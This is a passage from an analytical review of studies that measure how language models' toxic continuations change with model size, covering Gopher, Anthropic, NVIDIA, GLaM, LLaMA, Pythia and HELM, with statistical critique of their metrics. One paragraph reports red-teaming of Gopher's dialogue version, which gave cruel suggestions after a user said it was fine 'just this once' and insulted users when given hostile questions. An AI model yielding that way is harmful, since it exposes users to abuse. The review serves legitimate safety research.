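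The slight negative correlation between the toxicity of the two halves of the human-written sentences in RealToxicityPrompts is at least partly a result of how Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences. They deliberately included so many toxic sentences that many of the mild openings have abusive endings, which lowers the correlation. A model that imitated the original writers perfectly would not match the tone of its prompts. But the models learned from text that nobody had selected this way, where abuse may well tend to follow abuse, so the correlation may not count against the explanation.

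For non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability rises from 0.37 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, then falls to 0.36. If larger models only became better at matching tone, it should fall steadily. The rise may occur because many of these prompts were followed by abuse in their original text, which a better predictor of text may be more likely to anticipate, but this does not explain the later fall. The larger models may begin to match the prompt's mild tone, or the change in training settings may have contributed. The six models do not provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

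Rae and colleagues also measured how well the models recognise toxicity, using CivilComments, a set of online comments with human toxicity labels. The model read several labelled comments, half of them toxic, then a new comment and a question about whether it contained rude, hateful or similar language. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". They tested 10,000 comments and summarised the results as an AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, and it is 0.5 for random guessing.

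The smaller models did no better than guessing, and some did worse. The 280-billion-parameter model reached about 0.76 when given 20 labelled examples, a large improvement but still well below classifiers built for the purpose. It also made systematic errors about particular groups, such as tending to label harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. DeepMind's public announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), listed identifying toxic language among the areas that benefit from scale but did not mention the increase in toxic continuations.

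The model sizes at which toxicity detection improved and continuations became more toxic do not fit a simple link between the two. Continuations became more toxic across the smaller models, which could not detect toxicity, and barely changed between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, by which point detection had clearly improved. The paper connects the two results only loosely, remarking that following toxic inputs may help a model meant to detect toxicity and be a problem in other applications.

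This does not rule out a connection, because the detection test requires more than sensitivity to tone. The model must also infer from a few examples that it should answer a yes-or-no question about the last comment. A small model might detect hostility in a sentence well enough to continue it in the same tone, yet fail to infer the task. The better detection scores are therefore evidence that larger models can use information about toxicity when prompted to, but weak evidence about why their continuations are more toxic.

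### Adding a polite prompt

If larger models match their input more closely, a polite input should make them more polite. DeepMind's experiment with a dialogue prompt comes close to testing this. The prompt is about 800 tokens long and introduces a conversation between a user and an AI assistant called Gopher. It describes the assistant as "respectful, polite and inclusive" and includes a sample conversation in which the assistant behaves that way. The prompt doesn't change the models' parameters, so they are still base models.

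For this experiment, Rae and colleagues took 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 from each of four equal bands of toxicity scores. They used each question as the user's message and sampled 25 replies of up to 100 tokens from every model.

The increase with size disappeared. From 117 million parameters upwards, the replies tended to become slightly less toxic in larger models, except after the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues then looked at prompts that scored above 0.66 and compared each model with the 44-million one. Without the dialogue prompt, toxicity rose with size. With it, toxicity stayed close to the level of the smallest model. (Their discussion describes the first condition as "unprompted", meaning that it lacked the dialogue prompt. It does not refer to text generated from nothing.)

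Rae and colleagues suggested that larger models may take better account of the instruction to be polite. This extends their earlier explanation, since the input now contains a long courteous passage and one hostile question, and a model that uses the whole input should tend to continue courteously. The exception for the most toxic questions also makes sense if the passage makes a courteous reply more likely and the question makes it less likely. Anthropic's researchers had found a similar effect of prompting in their own models, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Gopher.

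However, the experiment changed several things at once. The ordinary test used sentence fragments, while this one used questions, and people may answer a rude question more civilly than they would finish a rude sentence. DeepMind's dialogue set-up also used a nucleus cut-off of 0.8 instead of 0.9, which excludes more unlikely tokens. To isolate the effect of the polite instruction, DeepMind would have needed to run the same questions in the same conversational format without it. The experiment does show that the increase in toxicity with model size depends on the setting, because the same six models showed it in one setting and not in the other.

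The polite prompt did not make the largest model safe either. In one conversation, a researcher asked it how to make someone's life hell, and it suggested getting help. In another, it called the same request unkind, but offered two cruel suggestions after the researcher said it was fine just this once. Rae and colleagues also described parallel work in which other researchers used Gopher to write hostile questions. These questions led the dialogue version to insult the user and repeat discriminatory jokes from its training data. Its replies occasionally mentioned a rule just before breaking it.

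## Size trends in other laboratories' model families

Between 2021 and 2024, four developers and one outside team measured toxicity at several model sizes within families other than Gopher. All of them gave the models prompts, so their results don't cover unprompted generation. The results range from a steady rise in toxicity with size to no change. The choice of metric explains only part of this disagreement.

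### Anthropic: a rise up to 52 billion parameters

Anthropic's seven models range from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly three to five times the size of the one before. Anthropic trained each model on 400 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, about 90% natural language and 10% Python code, without repeating any of it. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic's researchers drew 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RTP and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, with the usual nucleus cut-off of 0.9.

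For convenience, the researchers scored the continuations with an open-source classifier, trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, rather than with Perspective. Its scores for the sampled prompts correlated with Perspective's at 0.83, and the researchers did not expect Perspective to change their main findings. They are probably right, but people wrote the prompts, so the check does not show whether the two classifiers agree equally well on the broken sentences of a very small model and the fluent ones of a large model.

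The average toxicity score rose with every increase in size, after toxic and non-toxic prompts alike. The paper shows these averages only in charts, but it also shows how the scores are distributed, which helps to explain the rise. Most continuations have scores near a low peak, and a smaller group has scores near a high one. Larger models have more of their continuations in the high group. If q is the share in the high group, and the two groups have typical scores *l* and *h*, then roughly

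average score = (1 − q)·*l* + q·*h*

The average therefore rises in proportion to q. Larger models seem to have produced clearly toxic text more often, rather than making all their text slightly more toxic.

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, computed from the same continuations, varied much less regularly with model size. The researchers attributed this to the use of a maximum in the first metric and a cut-off in the second. The small number of prompts probably also contributed. With 500 prompts, a toxicity probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is enough to obscure a modest trend.

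Anthropic also tested placing a long, polite conversation before each prompt. In this format, the user asked for help completing a sentence so that it would "say something non-toxic", and the assistant agreed. For toxic prompts, the conversation reduced toxicity more in larger models, with the bigger reductions starting at about 12 billion parameters. With the conversation included, toxicity appeared to fall with model size instead of rising.

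The models in this experiment often went on to write the user's reply as well, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!" These pleasantries lowered the average score by more than the polite conversation itself did, so the researchers had to stop the models from writing them.

### NVIDIA: almost no change up to 530 billion

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) covers the widest range of sizes, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. The researchers measured the toxicity of five NVIDIA models before trying to reduce it. NVIDIA had trained all five on the same English corpus, which combined 15 datasets.

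Wang and colleagues followed the original RTP procedure closely. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt in the full set of about 100,000, and scored the continuations with Perspective before May 2022. The last column below gives the models' average accuracy on nine language tasks.

| Parameters | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Task accuracy |
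|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 46.7% |
| 357 million | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 50.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 54.3% |
| 8.3 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 60.0% |
| 530 billion | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 64.6% |

The largest model has about 4,200 times as many parameters as the smallest and is much better at the tasks, but its toxicity figures are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues concluded that toxicity comes from the training data and not from model size.

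The table is good evidence that size mattered little for non-toxic prompts, because a toxicity probability near 0.5 could have risen or fallen substantially. If every non-toxic prompt had the same chance of a toxic continuation, the change from 0.48 to 0.51 would mean that the fraction of toxic continuations rose from about 2.6% to 2.8%. With some 77,000 prompts, this difference is probably real, but it is small.

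The metrics don't fully support the conclusion for toxic prompts. Toxicity probability is already 0.88 in the smallest model, so saturation could hide a considerable increase. As with the Gopher models, average scores might have shown a rise that is not visible in these metrics. The slight increase up to 1.3 billion parameters and the slight decline afterwards also resemble the Gopher figures.

Wang and colleagues checked their results with human readers. For each of 300 prompts, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens, and the researchers kept the one Perspective scored as most toxic. Five annotators then judged each selected continuation. The human ratings also showed similar toxicity at all sizes. Across 19 models and model variants, average human ratings and Perspective scores correlated at 0.97.

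This supports using Perspective to compare models that differ a lot, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of size. Many of the 19 models had been detoxified in some way, and the large gaps between those and the original models account for much of the correlation. The annotators also saw only the worst of 25 continuations, so their ratings would not reflect an increase in the number of toxic continuations, for the same reason the metrics do not.

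A size trend did appear after detoxification, because the larger models were harder to change. When Wang and colleagues trained each model further on non-toxic text that it had generated itself, toxicity probability over all prompts fell from 57% to 30% in the smallest model, but only from 59% to 43% in the largest. More training data or more passes through it lowered the largest model's figure to about 40%.

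### GLaM: no trend in average scores

Google's GLaM is harder to reconcile with the Gopher result because its researchers did look at average scores. *GLaM* used almost the same test as DeepMind, sampling 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 10,000 random RTP prompts and scoring them with Perspective. Like Rae and colleagues, the researchers grouped the prompts by toxicity and plotted the average toxicity of each group's continuations against model size. The averages were fairly constant across sizes, and expected maximum toxicity did not change with scale either.

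The paper reports these results in a chart, without a table of values, so a small trend is possible. The smallest sparse model differed from the others, and the paper suggests that small models of this type may be less stable.

The size of a sparse model can be counted in two ways, because the model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The largest GLaM model has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses about 97 billion of them at a time. The family also includes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and toxicity was similar in both types. The constancy of toxicity across sizes therefore does not seem to depend on whether one counts all the parameters or only those used for each token.

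The main difference from DeepMind's procedure was that GLaM's researchers used top-k sampling, which draws each token from a fixed number of the most likely ones (here 40), instead of nucleus sampling, which lets that number vary. The training data also differed. The two papers do not show which of these differences removed the trend, or whether a trend would have appeared without them.

*GLaM* also compared the model's continuations with the original human ones. The human toxicity scores were relatively high after mild prompts and fell slightly as the prompts became more toxic, whereas the model's rose. Gehman and colleagues report that the human continuations in RTP scored 0.38 on average and the prompts 0.29. These figures mostly reflect how the sentences were selected, so they cannot serve as a normal level of toxicity for judging a model.

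Another chart shows that, for GLaM's dense model with 8 billion parameters, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a low-toxicity prompt was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. An even spread would give an expected maximum toxicity and a toxicity probability of 0.5 each, very close to NVIDIA's figures for non-toxic prompts.

### LLaMA: an increase only at the largest size

Meta tested its four LLaMA models on all of the roughly 100,000 RTP prompts. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt has one continuation. Meta ran the test twice, the second time putting an instruction before each prompt to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner". *LLaMA* reports the average Perspective scores.

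| Parameters | Plain prompts | With the polite instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 13 billion | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 33 billion | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| 65 billion | 0.128 | 0.141 |

The paper describes toxicity as increasing with size, but on plain prompts the three smallest models have practically the same average score, and the whole increase of about 20% comes between 33 and 65 billion parameters. With so many prompts, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.001, so the choice of prompts cannot explain the jump.

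A difference in training length is also unlikely to explain the jump between the 33-billion and 65-billion models, because those two used about the same computing time per parameter. Both used roughly 40% more per parameter than the two smaller models, which suggests that Meta trained the larger pair on more text. Something else about the 65-billion run could still be responsible, since there is only one model of each size.

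The polite instruction had the opposite effect from the one in Anthropic's experiment. It lowered toxicity in the three smaller models and raised it in the largest. The paper gives no explanation. Anthropic's models had a long sample conversation to imitate, while the LLaMA models had only a one-sentence instruction, and base models often don't follow instructions reliably. That might explain a weak effect, but not why the largest model became more toxic.

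### Pythia: most of the rise comes early

The most detailed curve of toxicity against model size comes from Jain and colleagues, who work outside the laboratory that built the models. They tested 62 models in up to 17 languages and used the Pythia suite to isolate the effect of size. They made their prompts by cutting whole web documents in half, so the average prompt has about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in RTP. For each of 5,000 English prompts, they sampled 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens and scored them with Perspective.

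| Parameters | Average toxicity score | Toxicity probability, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.210 | 0.375 |
| 160 million | 0.249 | 0.430 |
| 410 million | 0.295 | 0.467 |
| 1 billion | 0.312 | 0.487 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.318 | 0.485 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.323 | 0.486 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.328 | 0.497 |
| 12 billion | 0.328 | 0.493 |

The average score rises by more than half, but nearly three quarters of the increase comes before 410 million parameters and about 86% before 1 billion. From 2.8 billion upwards, the differences are negligible. Toxicity probability follows a similar pattern. In this family, a metric based on the worst continuation did detect the early rise. With only 10 continuations and toxicity probabilities below 0.5, it was far below its maximum.

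Jain and colleagues suggested that toxic language belongs to the rarer part of the training data, which only a large enough model can reproduce. They compared this with memorisation, which also improves with size.

Part of the Pythia trend may come from memorisation. The researchers took some of their English prompts from the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained. A larger model is more likely to have memorised how a document continues, and if the document was abusive, the continuation would be too. Testing the models on prompts from documents written after they were trained would show how much of the trend memorisation explains.

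The long prompts probably matter too. They give a model much more tone and context than half a sentence does, and larger models may make more use of it. Across the Pythia suite, the toxicity of prompts and continuations had a correlation of 0.71, among the highest of any family in the study. This fits the "like-for-like" explanation in the Gopher paper, but the figure pools all model sizes, so it does not show that larger models follow their prompts more closely.

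The study also includes two sizes of the Llama 2 base model. On prompts in English, French, German and Spanish, the average score was 0.271 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.298 for the 13-billion-parameter model, an increase of about 10%. Italian prompts gave a similar increase, from 0.256 to 0.286. Two sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend, but these increases occur in a size range where Pythia's scores had almost stopped changing.

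### Families of tuned models

Jain and colleagues analysed base models separately from models with later tuning. They state in their abstract, without qualification, that toxicity increases with model size, but their evidence for this comes from base models. Their results for tuned models were inconclusive.

| Tuned family | Prompts | Average toxicity score, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
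| Bloomz (560 million, 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion) | High-resource languages | 0.142, 0.176, 0.179, 0.173, 0.182 |
| Tulu 2 with preference tuning (7, 13 and 70 billion) | English, French, German, Spanish | 0.096, 0.108, 0.106 |
| Swallow, instruction-tuned (7, 13 and 70 billion) | Japanese | 0.159, 0.153, 0.145 |

Toxicity rises slightly with size in one family that reaches 70 billion parameters and falls slightly in another. In a third, Llama 2 Chat, it falls between 7 and 13 billion parameters, then rises part of the way back by 70 billion, from 0.078 to 0.088. Jain and colleagues found that the differences involving the 70-billion versions of Tulu 2 and Llama 2 Chat were all below 0.15 standard deviations. They speculated that developers may have adjusted the tuning less carefully for the smaller models, in which case the comparison would not isolate the effect of size.

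Bloomz's toxicity scores, like Pythia's, rise across the smaller models and then change little. However, Jain and colleagues thought the smallest Bloomz model might have scored low because its text was short and of poor quality. Its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This problem could affect base models too. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a Chinese-English model, reported that Perspective scores seemed to increase with sentence length, and therefore scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation. If a family's smallest models tend to stop early, they will look less toxic for that reason alone. Anthropic and NVIDIA limited this effect by capping continuations at 20 tokens, but the Pythia test allowed 512.

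### Is there a common curve?

The table collects the results for base models. An arrow runs from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Parameters | Prompts and continuations | Classifier | Metric | Change | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 million to 52 billion | 1,000 from RTP, 25 each | Open-source | Average score | Shown only in a chart | Rises throughout |
| NVIDIA, toxic prompts | 126 million to 530 billion | About 22,000 from RTP, 25 each | Perspective | Toxicity probability | 0.88 → 0.88 | Flat, near the ceiling |
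| NVIDIA, non-toxic prompts | 126 million to 530 billion | About 77,000 from RTP, 25 each | Perspective | Toxicity probability | 0.48 → 0.51 | Very slight early rise |
| GLaM | Up to 1.2 trillion | 10,000 from RTP, 25 each | Perspective | Average score | Shown only in a chart | Roughly flat |
| LLaMA, plain prompts | 7 to 65 billion | About 100,000 from RTP, 1 each | Perspective | Average score | 0.106 → 0.128 | Flat to 33 billion, then higher |
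| LLaMA, polite instruction | 7 to 65 billion | About 100,000 from RTP, 1 each | Perspective | Average score | 0.081 → 0.141 | Uneven, then much higher |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 5,000 English half-documents, 10 each | Perspective | Average score | 0.210 → 0.328 | Early rise, then a plateau |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 20,000 half-documents in four languages, 10 each | Perspective | Average score | 0.271 → 0.298 | Higher at 13 billion |

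In Pythia, toxicity rises with size among the smallest models and then levels off. Rae and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher's average scores after toxic prompts. The early rise plausibly holds for very small models in general, given how incoherently they write. GLaM is the clearest exception among small models, but its smallest models were larger than Pythia's or Gopher's, so its results may not include the steepest part of the rise.

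The plateau at larger sizes is much less certain. Toxicity kept rising up to 52 billion parameters in Anthropic's models, rose between 33 and 65 billion in LLaMA, and was higher at 13 billion than at 7 billion in Llama 2. Most of these increases fall between 7.1 and 280 billion, where DeepMind had no models, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. The evidence for a plateau therefore comes mainly from GLaM, NVIDIA's figures for non-toxic prompts, and the two largest Gopher models.

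The model size at which toxicity levels off probably differs between families. If toxicity rises with size because a model must predict text well enough to sustain an abusive passage, the size needed should depend on the training data, the length of training and the length of the prompt. It would then be a coincidence if all families had the same threshold, such as 2.8 or 7 billion parameters.

Above about 1 billion parameters, changing the model family can affect toxicity more than changing the size. On Jain and colleagues' English prompts, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.328, while MPT-7B, a base model of nearly the same size from another developer, scored 0.285. That gap is more than twice the whole change within Pythia from 1 to 12 billion parameters. On the prompts in four languages, the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 scored 0.303, higher than either size of Llama 2.

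This limits what studies can show when they test several families at one size each. *UniDetox* (2025), for example, tests a detoxification method on GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B. The base families in the table are also several years old. Developers have since changed how much text they train on and how they filter it, so the curves may not apply to current base models.

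## What HELM measured across many model families

The size trends reported so far come from teams that used different prompts, sampling methods and metrics, so some of the disagreement between families may be due to differences in the tests. HELM reduces this problem because Liang and colleagues ran the same tests on every model. However, they covered only a few sizes of each family and tested each model on a fairly small number of prompts.

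### Thirty models, but few size series

Liang and colleagues sorted their 30 models into 16 families, whose members differ only in size. They could download ten of the models, reached 17 through restricted online interfaces, and were given access to three closed models by their owners for the study. HELM lacks Gopher and Google's PaLM, two of the best-known families of the time, because the researchers could not get access to them.

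Most of the 16 families say nothing about size. Going by the list of models, nine have a single member. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models and its code models make up two more, but OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of most of them. That leaves five families of text models with at least two known sizes:

- GPT-3 (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters)
- Cohere's models (410 million, 6.1 billion, 13.1 billion and 52.4 billion)
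- AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (7.5 billion, 17 billion and 178 billion)
- Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG (6.7 billion and 530 billion)
- Meta's OPT (66 billion and 175 billion)

HELM measured toxicity both in everyday tasks and in tests built to provoke it. The everyday tasks were 12 of the 16 core scenarios. The other four are multiple-choice tests, in which the model writes no text for a classifier to score. To provoke toxicity, Liang and colleagues gave the models sentence openings from RTP and BOLD, a similar set with milder prompts.

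The main metric in every case is the toxic fraction. Liang and colleagues preferred Perspective to newer classifiers that do better on hate-speech leaderboards, because other researchers had documented Perspective's weaknesses.

Pozzobon and colleagues found two peculiarities in how HELM calculates the toxic fraction on RTP. If a model writes the same toxic text several times for one prompt, HELM counts it once but still divides by all five continuations. HELM also uses the score for the first passage that Perspective picks out in a text, whereas the usual RTP procedure uses the score for the whole text. Partly for these reasons, they warn against comparing HELM's figures with those from studies that followed the original procedure.

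### Toxicity in ordinary tasks

Toxicity was low in HELM's core scenarios, with the clear exception of NarrativeQA, in which the model answers questions about stories. Liang and colleagues thought the stories probably led the models towards toxic language. They took the low rates elsewhere as a generally good sign for using language models in products.

The low rates partly reflect the tasks. A model that classifies a film review as positive or negative only has to write a word or two, so it has little opportunity to produce toxic text, even if it would in another setting.

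Rates this low also make it very hard to detect an effect of size. Suppose a small model writes something toxic in 0.1% of its answers and a larger one in 0.2%. HELM typically used at most 1,000 test items per scenario, so we would expect about one toxic answer from the small model and two from the larger one. The rate would have doubled, but a difference of one answer could easily be due to chance. The finding that toxicity was "largely constant across models" is therefore very weak evidence about whether toxicity depends on size, though it is good evidence that toxicity was rare in these tasks.

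Liang and colleagues also compared every pair of models on each scenario and recorded which one was more toxic. T0++, with 11 billion parameters, was the most toxic by this measure, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was among the less toxic. These comparisons don't show how large the differences are, so they are weak evidence against a size effect. A model with two toxic answers in 1,000 counts as more toxic than a model with one, just as it would if it had 200.

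The ranking also differs on other prompts. On the non-toxic prompts in RTP, the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had the highest toxicity of any model in HELM.

Accuracy did rise with size within each family in the same experiments, so HELM can detect a large effect of size. The average correlation between toxicity and the other measures, including accuracy, was near zero. Liang and colleagues attributed this to toxicity rates being nearly constant and close to zero.

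One of HELM's core scenarios tests whether models can detect toxicity in online comments, an ability that DeepMind had found improves with size in the Gopher family. Most models in HELM were poor at it. The 175-billion-parameter OPT, one of the more accurate models overall, got 50.1% right, no better than guessing. It still continued toxic prompts with toxic text about as often as other models. This fits the Gopher results for small models, which also continued abuse but could not label it.

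### Tests with sentence openings

BOLD's prompts are the first six to nine words of Wikipedia articles that mention a profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. These openings are mostly neutral, so a toxic continuation is even harder to attribute to the prompt than it is with RTP.

Liang and colleagues found that YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from Yandex, had the highest toxic fraction after toxic RTP prompts, at 15.7%. Eight other models reached at least 10%. After non-toxic RTP prompts, the highest fraction was 3.4%, for the largest GPT-3, and YaLM's was 2.8%. On BOLD, the 66-billion-parameter OPT had a toxic fraction of 1.8%, and every other model, including the larger OPT, stayed below 1%.

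The models that reached 10% after toxic prompts include the 7.5-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 and the 11-billion-parameter T0++, but not the largest model in the study, the 530-billion-parameter TNLG.

### The figures by family

Stanford kept adding models to HELM after the paper appeared. Pozzobon and colleagues published the RTP results from a later release, v0.2.2, which covered 37 models, including Aleph Alpha's Luminous family. The table gives the scores as HELM reported them. It omits Cohere's models, whose toxic fractions of about 0.02 on toxic prompts are probably due largely to how their interface sampled text.

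| Model | Toxic fraction, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability (k = 5), toxic prompts | Toxic fraction, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 0.088 | 0.291 | 0.020 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.021 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.090 | 0.274 | 0.023 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.105 | 0.305 | 0.034 |
| Jurassic-1, 7.5 billion | 0.086 | 0.278 | 0.017 |
| Jurassic-1, 17 billion | 0.094 | 0.287 | 0.018 |
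| Jurassic-1, 178 billion | 0.091 | 0.251 | 0.021 |
| TNLG, 6.7 billion | 0.096 | 0.305 | 0.021 |
| TNLG, 530 billion | 0.091 | 0.274 | 0.025 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 0.092 | 0.296 | 0.024 |
| OPT, 175 billion | 0.081 | 0.247 | 0.024 |
| Luminous Base (smallest) | 0.041 | 0.126 | 0.011 |
| Luminous Extended | 0.043 | 0.130 | 0.013 |
| Luminous Supreme (largest) | 0.085 | 0.148 | 0.027 |

After toxic prompts, the largest GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Luminous models have a higher toxic fraction than the smallest models in their families, while the largest TNLG and OPT models have a lower one. The differences are small except in Luminous. The largest GPT-3 model has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its toxic fraction is 0.017 higher.

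Models of the same size can differ much more than this. T5 and T0++ both have 11 billion parameters, but their toxic fractions after toxic prompts were 0.014 and 0.118. Liang and colleagues point out that T5's developers did not design it for this kind of prompting, so its low figure may be a poor guide to how toxic its writing would be in a fairer test.

The Jurassic-1 figures also conflict with the original paper, which reports that all three models wrote toxic text in at least 10% of their continuations. In v0.2.2, the rates range from 8.6% to 9.4%. This may be because the models changed, since Liang and colleagues warn that companies may update the systems behind their interfaces, sometimes without announcing it. The shift between the two versions of the test is about as large as most of the differences between smaller and larger models in the table.

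### How large the noise is

Even if nothing else changed, the figures would come out differently with another sample of prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues say that HELM used 1,000 RTP prompts and five continuations of each. Suppose first that all 1,000 prompts were toxic. If the five continuations of a prompt were independent, a toxic fraction of 0.09 would have a standard error of

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 5,000) ≈ 0.004

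If the five were always alike, four of them would add no information, and the standard error would be

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009

However, the published figures imply that far fewer of the prompts were toxic. With a fixed number of prompts, toxicity probability can only take certain values. Every toxicity probability in the table, and those of more than 20 other models in the release, is a multiple of 1/223 to three decimal places. For example, 0.126 is 28/223 and 0.291 is 65/223. HELM therefore seems to have drawn its 1,000 prompts from RTP as a whole, with 223 of them toxic, which is very close to the 22% share in the full set.

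With 223 prompts, the two standard errors become 0.009 and 0.019. The toxicity probabilities narrow this range too. The smallest GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 29% of the toxic prompts. Its toxic fraction of 0.088 means 0.44 toxic continuations per prompt on average, or about 1.5 for each prompt that had any. The standard error is lowest, at 0.010, if each of those prompts had one or two toxic continuations, and highest, at 0.013, if each had one or five.

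The other models in the table, except Luminous, have similar ranges, so 0.012 is a reasonable standard error for any of them. The standard error of the difference between two models is then about √2 × 0.012 = 0.017, so a difference has to reach roughly 0.033 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

After toxic prompts, none of the gaps between model sizes within GPT-3, Jurassic-1, TNLG or OPT is close to statistically significant. The rise of 0.017 in GPT-3 is one standard error, and a difference of that size often occurs by chance.

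The difference between the smallest and largest Luminous models, 0.044, does pass the test, but it may not show that the larger model produced abusive text much more readily. Luminous Base wrote at least one toxic continuation for 28 of the 223 prompts, and Luminous Supreme did so for 33. Nearly all of the increase comes from how many toxic continuations HELM counted for each of those prompts, about 1.6 for the smallest model and 2.9 for the largest. HELM counts repeated text only once. If the smaller model tended to repeat itself word for word while the larger one varied its wording slightly, the toxic fraction could double without much change in how readily the models produced abusive text. Reading the continuations, which Stanford has published, would settle whether this happened.

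Averaging across families reduces the noise. In the four families other than Luminous, toxicity rose by an average of 0.0015 from the smallest model to the largest, with a standard error of about 0.0085. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 20%. This range rules out a doubling of toxicity with size as the typical pattern in these families, but not a modest increase. The average is only a rough guide, because it treats a 500-fold increase in model size in GPT-3 the same as a less than threefold increase in OPT.

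The results differ slightly after non-toxic prompts. There were about 777 of these, and the toxic fraction is lower, so the standard error is only about 0.003 to 0.004 for the GPT-3 models. GPT-3's toxic fraction rises with each increase in model size, from 0.020 to 0.034, a difference of 2.5 to 3.2 standard errors. The fraction also rises by 0.004 for both Jurassic-1 and TNLG, and stays level for OPT.

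This may be an effect of size, which was not clear in Gopher, but I would not put much weight on it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 texts with a later version of Perspective, the increase shrank to 0.019 to 0.027, which is within the noise. NVIDIA's own test found almost no change with size, using about 77,000 non-toxic prompts and models that included its 530-billion-parameter one.

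### What a paired test would add

The calculations above treat two models as if they had been given separate samples of prompts. In fact HELM gave every model the same ones. Some prompts provoke abuse from almost any model, and if both models in a comparison face an unusually provocative set, both toxic fractions go up and the gap between them is largely unaffected. A paired test takes this into account by computing the difference prompt by prompt. If the two models' results have a correlation of r across prompts, then

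SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a gap after toxic prompts falls from 0.017 to 0.012, and the smallest significant gap falls from about 0.033 to 0.024. GPT-3's increase of 0.017 would still be too small to be significant. Reliably detecting effects of that size would also require more toxic prompts.

The correlation cannot be calculated from averages, but it can be calculated from the results for individual prompts that Stanford's AIMS project has released from HELM v0.4.0. These results cover 42 models and 2,006 items, with five continuations per prompt. AIMS cautions that they are not directly comparable with the metrics of Gehman and colleagues, which use 25 continuations. This does not affect a paired test, because it only compares models within HELM.

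Newer HELM results are unlikely to extend the series, because Stanford's later HELM Safety leaderboard mainly tests whether models comply with harmful requests and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Scores on these tests don't show how a model would continue a toxic sentence.

### Most of the models are past Gopher's plateau

Even if toxicity is flat within the families in the table, that would not contradict the Gopher result, because Rae and colleagues reported that the effect of size levels off near 7.1 billion parameters. Of the 25 models in the original HELM study whose sizes are known, 18 are larger than that. The smallest Jurassic-1 has 7.5 billion parameters, the smallest TNLG has 6.7 billion and the smaller OPT has 66 billion. If these families followed Gopher's curve exactly, their toxicity scores in HELM should barely change with size.

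Only the GPT-3 and Cohere families include models well below 6 billion parameters. Because of the problem with Cohere's sampling, only GPT-3 is a useful test of the range where toxicity rose in Gopher. GPT-3's toxic fraction after toxic prompts barely changes between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.088 to 0.090, which on its face is evidence against a rise.

The evidence is weak, however, because HELM would probably have missed a rise of the expected size. In the Pythia suite, the average toxicity score increased by about 11% between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The same proportional increase would raise GPT-3's toxic fraction from 0.088 to 0.098, a difference less than a third as large as the one needed for statistical significance. The comparison is approximate because Pythia's figures are average scores after much longer prompts. Most of Pythia's increase came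 at even smaller sizes, where HELM has no models.

HELM is more informative about larger models because it includes some between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a range where DeepMind had none. Leaving out Cohere's models again, v0.2.2 has four models with 6 to 7.5 billion parameters (GPT-J, TNLG, and one each from the GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 families) and four with 175 to 178 billion (OPT, BLOOM, and one each from GPT-3 and Jurassic-1). After toxic prompts, the toxic fraction averages 0.089 for the smaller models and 0.093 for the larger ones.

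This makes a large increase across that range unlikely, at least for models trained the way developers trained them from 2020 to 2022, but a smaller increase is possible. Sampling error alone could hide an increase of up to about a quarter, and differences in training data between the two groups could hide a larger one. LLaMA's average toxicity score rose by about 20% between 33 and 65 billion parameters, and HELM's figures are too noisy to show whether that rise was specific to LLaMA.

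## How prompt choice and text sampling shape the trend

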